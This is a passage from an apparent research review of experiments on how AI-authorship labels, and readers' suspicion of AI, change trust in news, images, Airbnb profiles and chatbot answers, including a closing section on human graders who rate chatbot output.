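In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, participants also did not suspect AI when they read professional-quality public health messages without a label. A label at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. An organization that leaves out the label may therefore protect its message but risk damaging its reputation if readers later learn that AI was used.

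People sometimes suspect that unlabeled text came from an AI, especially when researchers ask them about it, as Gallegos and colleagues did. Readers who are already looking for faults, like those in the fallacy experiment, may also treat unlabeled text much as they treat AI text.

People also sometimes suspect that genuine material is AI-made. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI-made image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-made. Interest in the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among those who believed the image was AI-made. Adena and colleagues conclude that these beliefs drive behavior, but prior distrust of an outlet may also make people more likely to suspect its pictures.

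### When readers think that AI wrote only some of the texts

Suspecting AI use does not always lower trust. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a website where people rent out their homes. The hosts had written all the profiles themselves. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected each host to keep a clean home, care about their needs and not cheat them. The researchers averaged the three ratings.

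In the first experiment, one group believed that the hosts had written all ten profiles. The other group watched a short video of an invented AI system and believed that it had written them all. The analysis covered 389 people, and the average rating was 66.64 in both groups.

This result does not rule out a small penalty. If people's average ratings varied about as much as they did in the third experiment, chance could have hidden a difference of up to about 2.4 points. A penalty of 4% of the scale would probably have shown up, but one of 2% might not have.

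The second experiment used the same profiles, but all 197 people in the analysis believed that AI had written some of them. They did not know which, and they rated how likely each profile was to be AI-written on a six-point scale. For each step towards "definitely AI-generated", trust was 2.5 points lower for profiles that earlier readers had found trustworthy and 0.8 points lower for those they had found untrustworthy. This alone doesn't show that suspicion lowered trust, because people may have guessed "AI" for hosts they already disliked.

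The third experiment dealt with this problem by choosing profiles in advance. Other people had picked out 15 profiles that looked AI-written and 15 that looked human-written, all about equally trustworthy. The researchers then randomly divided 208 people into four groups, each of which saw some profiles of both kinds. These averages follow from the regression results that Jakesch and colleagues report:

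| What participants believed | Human-looking profiles | AI-looking profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| AI wrote some, without labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some, and labels showed which | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first guessed which | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

People who thought that hosts had written everything trusted the AI-looking profiles slightly more than the others. In the other three groups, this difference reversed. It reversed even when the profiles were labeled, so uncertainty about the source cannot be the whole explanation. It also reversed in the group that saw no labels and made no guesses, though less clearly than in the other two, so the effect did not depend on asking people about AI.

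Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. They suggest that people use the source as a clue only when it varies between profiles. The comments from participants fit this explanation. Participants rarely called AI-written profiles inaccurate, but they often found them unemotional or inauthentic, and one wondered what else a host who used AI would be lazy about. Using AI does not make a host lazier than the others if they all use the same system.

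Longoni and colleagues also found a larger penalty for AI-labeled news when each reader saw both kinds of label. But the British readers who saw only one article, and Zhu and Molnar's participants, who saw only one email, also penalized AI. Without a second text, they may have compared the one they saw with what they thought was normal, since most people probably still expect journalists to write the news and friends to write their own thank-you notes.

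On this reading, a set is "mixed" if the reader thinks that some authors in that setting use AI and others do not. The penalty should then shrink wherever AI writing becomes standard. Consistent with this, reminding British readers that AI use in news was growing reduced the penalty. For now, many settings are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines reviews by readers who suspect AI authorship, describes Amazon as a mixed setting because buyers cannot verify who wrote a book and may suspect any title.

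### How a label on one item affects the others

When some news stories are labeled false, readers may believe the unlabeled ones more because they assume those have passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues introduced this idea, called the implied truth effect, in 2020. An AI label might have a similar effect if readers assume that people made the unlabeled items.

Researchers have now found this effect for AI labels on images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine photographs, and six had images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading," on three of the six AI images. Participants said whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

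Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them, by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Belief in the unlabeled images rose by 0.05 standard deviations. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same kind of effect in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labeling only some of the content made the rest seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in the posts that carried them, even when the claims in those posts were true.

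Trusting unlabeled items more can be reasonable. In the German experiment, half of the 12 images were genuine. When three of the AI images were labeled, six of the nine unlabeled images (67%) were genuine. A reader who knew that the labels were correct therefore had good reason to trust an unlabeled image more than if no images were labeled. The harm is that readers could also place this extra trust in the three unlabeled AI images.

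The net effect depends on how many AI images get a label. If the gain was the same for every unlabeled image, average belief in the six AI images fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while belief in the genuine ones rose by 0.05. People would have become better at telling the two kinds apart. If a platform labeled only one AI image in ten and the gain stayed the same size, average belief in AI images would rise slightly. But the gain might be smaller with so few labels, because readers might not assume that anyone had checked the rest.

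Platforms are likely to miss some AI content even where the law requires labels on all of it, as China's has since September 2025. Altay and Gilardi simulated this with text by leaving half of the AI-written headlines unlabeled in two of their groups.

The results for images may not carry over to written statements. If AI generated a picture of a boxer holding a flag, the picture is no evidence that the event happened, so an AI label is directly relevant to the question the German participants answered. But an AI can write a true sentence about a lake as easily as a person can. A missing label should therefore be weaker evidence about whether a sentence is true than about whether a photograph is real.

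The third Airbnb experiment offers weak evidence of a similar effect for text. When labels showed which profiles were supposedly AI-written, trust in those profiles fell by 2.4 points and trust in the others rose by almost 2. The rise could easily be due to chance, and the other profiles had their own label, "regular profile," but the rise accounts for nearly half of the resulting gap in trust. An experiment that shows readers labeled and unlabeled texts side by side may therefore overstate how much the AI label lowers belief, because belief in the unlabeled texts may rise.

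### What the label says the AI did

Even a correct label can leave the AI's role unclear. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider had 415 Americans read a short article about a fashion trend. The article seemed to come from either the news agency Reuters or a company's blog, and a label near the headline described it as "AI-generated," "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced."

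Readers found the story least credible when the label used the word "generated" and most credible when it used "influenced." The wording did not affect how credible they found the publisher, though they rated Reuters above the blog. Readers apparently treated the word as information about the story and judged the publisher by their existing opinion of it.

The three words describe different ways of working, so readers were responding to more than tone. "Generated" suggests that the machine was the author, while "influenced" suggests that a person remained in charge. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study likewise trusted headlines more when an explanation gave a journalist the main role, and readers in Nahar and colleagues' study treated the label "human with AI assistance" much like "human."

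Merle, Krueger and Schneider had no group without a label, so they could not test whether "AI-influenced" lowers belief at all. A footnote explained the terms, which gave readers more help than many websites do. Even so, 53 of the original 500 participants could not correctly recall how the label had described the AI's role, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary readers, who may barely notice the wording.

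Some labels have become less specific. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info," a tag that links to further details. Readers who don't follow the link have to guess how much the AI did. If they assume it wrote everything, as Altay and Gilardi's readers did, they could doubt an article whose writer used AI only to correct grammar as much as a fully automated one.

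### Teaching people about generative AI

If readers cannot rely on labels, a general understanding of what AI can produce might help them more. Tulin and colleagues tested this with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, including a fake report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another group watched a video about using the same tools to make art, including a poem about a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video.

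Everyone then looked at eight unlabeled news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

The videos did not measurably improve discrimination. The average d' was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, and the confidence interval for the art group suggests a value of about 0.2. These differences could easily be due to chance. All three groups were close to guessing, so they had much room to improve.

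People who had watched the disinformation video called more of the news fake than people who had seen no video. Their odds of calling an item fake were 1.16 times as high, a difference of about four percentage points when answers are split almost evenly. The increase was similar for genuine and false items. The art video had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The evidence for this rise in distrust is weaker than it looks because the analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which exaggerates the certainty of any difference between groups. When Tulin and colleagues calculated the criterion for each person instead, it moved in the expected direction, but the change was not statistically significant. With the signs used here, where a positive c means leaning towards "false," c was 0.07 without a video, 0.19 after the art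 video and 0.22 after the disinformation video.

Across all groups, people judged only 46% of the items genuine. Tulin and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings may be replacing truth bias online with a bias towards disbelief. That is possible, but the group without a video leaned towards "fake" so slightly that the result may be due to chance. The question also prompted everyone to consider whether the event was real, and half of the items were false, so the figure cannot show how people judge news at home.

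The videos warned people but gave no advice on how to recognize a false item. Many people who saw the one about disinformation said it scared them or that they no longer knew what to believe. A lesson on checking sources might work better, because it would give people a way to act on their doubt.

### People who see only AI output

Companies that build chatbots pay people to grade the chatbots' answers, both for training and for testing. These graders often know that a machine wrote every answer, so the label cannot help them decide which ones to believe.

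The first Airbnb experiment is the closest match in the work on mixed sets. Based on its results, such graders should show little or no AI penalty and judge the answers about as they would if they thought people had written them all. Li and Yang's experiment fits this prediction, since putting an AI label on every health text made no difference to accuracy ratings compared with no labels.

Nahar and colleagues' results fit it less well. Their participants also saw a single label throughout, yet those shown the AI label rated flawed comments very differently from those shown the human label. A source label can therefore affect people's judgment even when they see only one.

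The kind of text may explain the difference. An Airbnb profile contains few claims that a reader can check, while each flawed comment contained an error that a careful reader could find. Grading is more like judging those comments. If graders respond as Nahar's participants did, they will be no harsher on answers they know a machine wrote than on unlabeled answers, but they will be more lenient on answers labeled as human.

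Graders also differ from both groups of participants. Their instructions tell them to look for mistakes, so they do not start from the truth-default. They may also grade hundreds of answers and learn how often the system is wrong, as Dietvorst's participants learned about the forecasting model. Their leaning towards "true" or "false" may eventually depend more on this experience than on their initial assumptions about AI.

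Graders need information that differs between answers to tell good ones from bad ones. *Beyond "Made with AI"* tested an indicator of how much outside evidence supported a text. With it, 81 participants separated true summaries from fabricated ones by 1.82 standard deviations. But the researchers had set the indicator to be right every time, so people only had to follow it. When they tested an automatic version on 200 AI answers, it would have ranked a sound answer above one with invented content only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

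The prediction changes if a test mixes answers by people with answers by AI and hides which is which. Graders may then guess the source and mark down answers that sound machine-written. In the third Airbnb experiment, profiles that looked AI-written were rated lower, although people had written all of them. A human expert with a stiff style could lose marks in the same way, while a chatbot with a relaxed style could avoid the penalty.

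None of these experiments tested working graders, so the prediction for them is inferred from other readers and tasks. A direct test would give three groups of graders the same true and false answers. One group would believe that AI wrote all the answers, another that people wrote them all, and the third that the set was mixed. If the Airbnb result holds for graders, the first two groups should have about the same criterion, and the third should be warier of answers that look machine-made.
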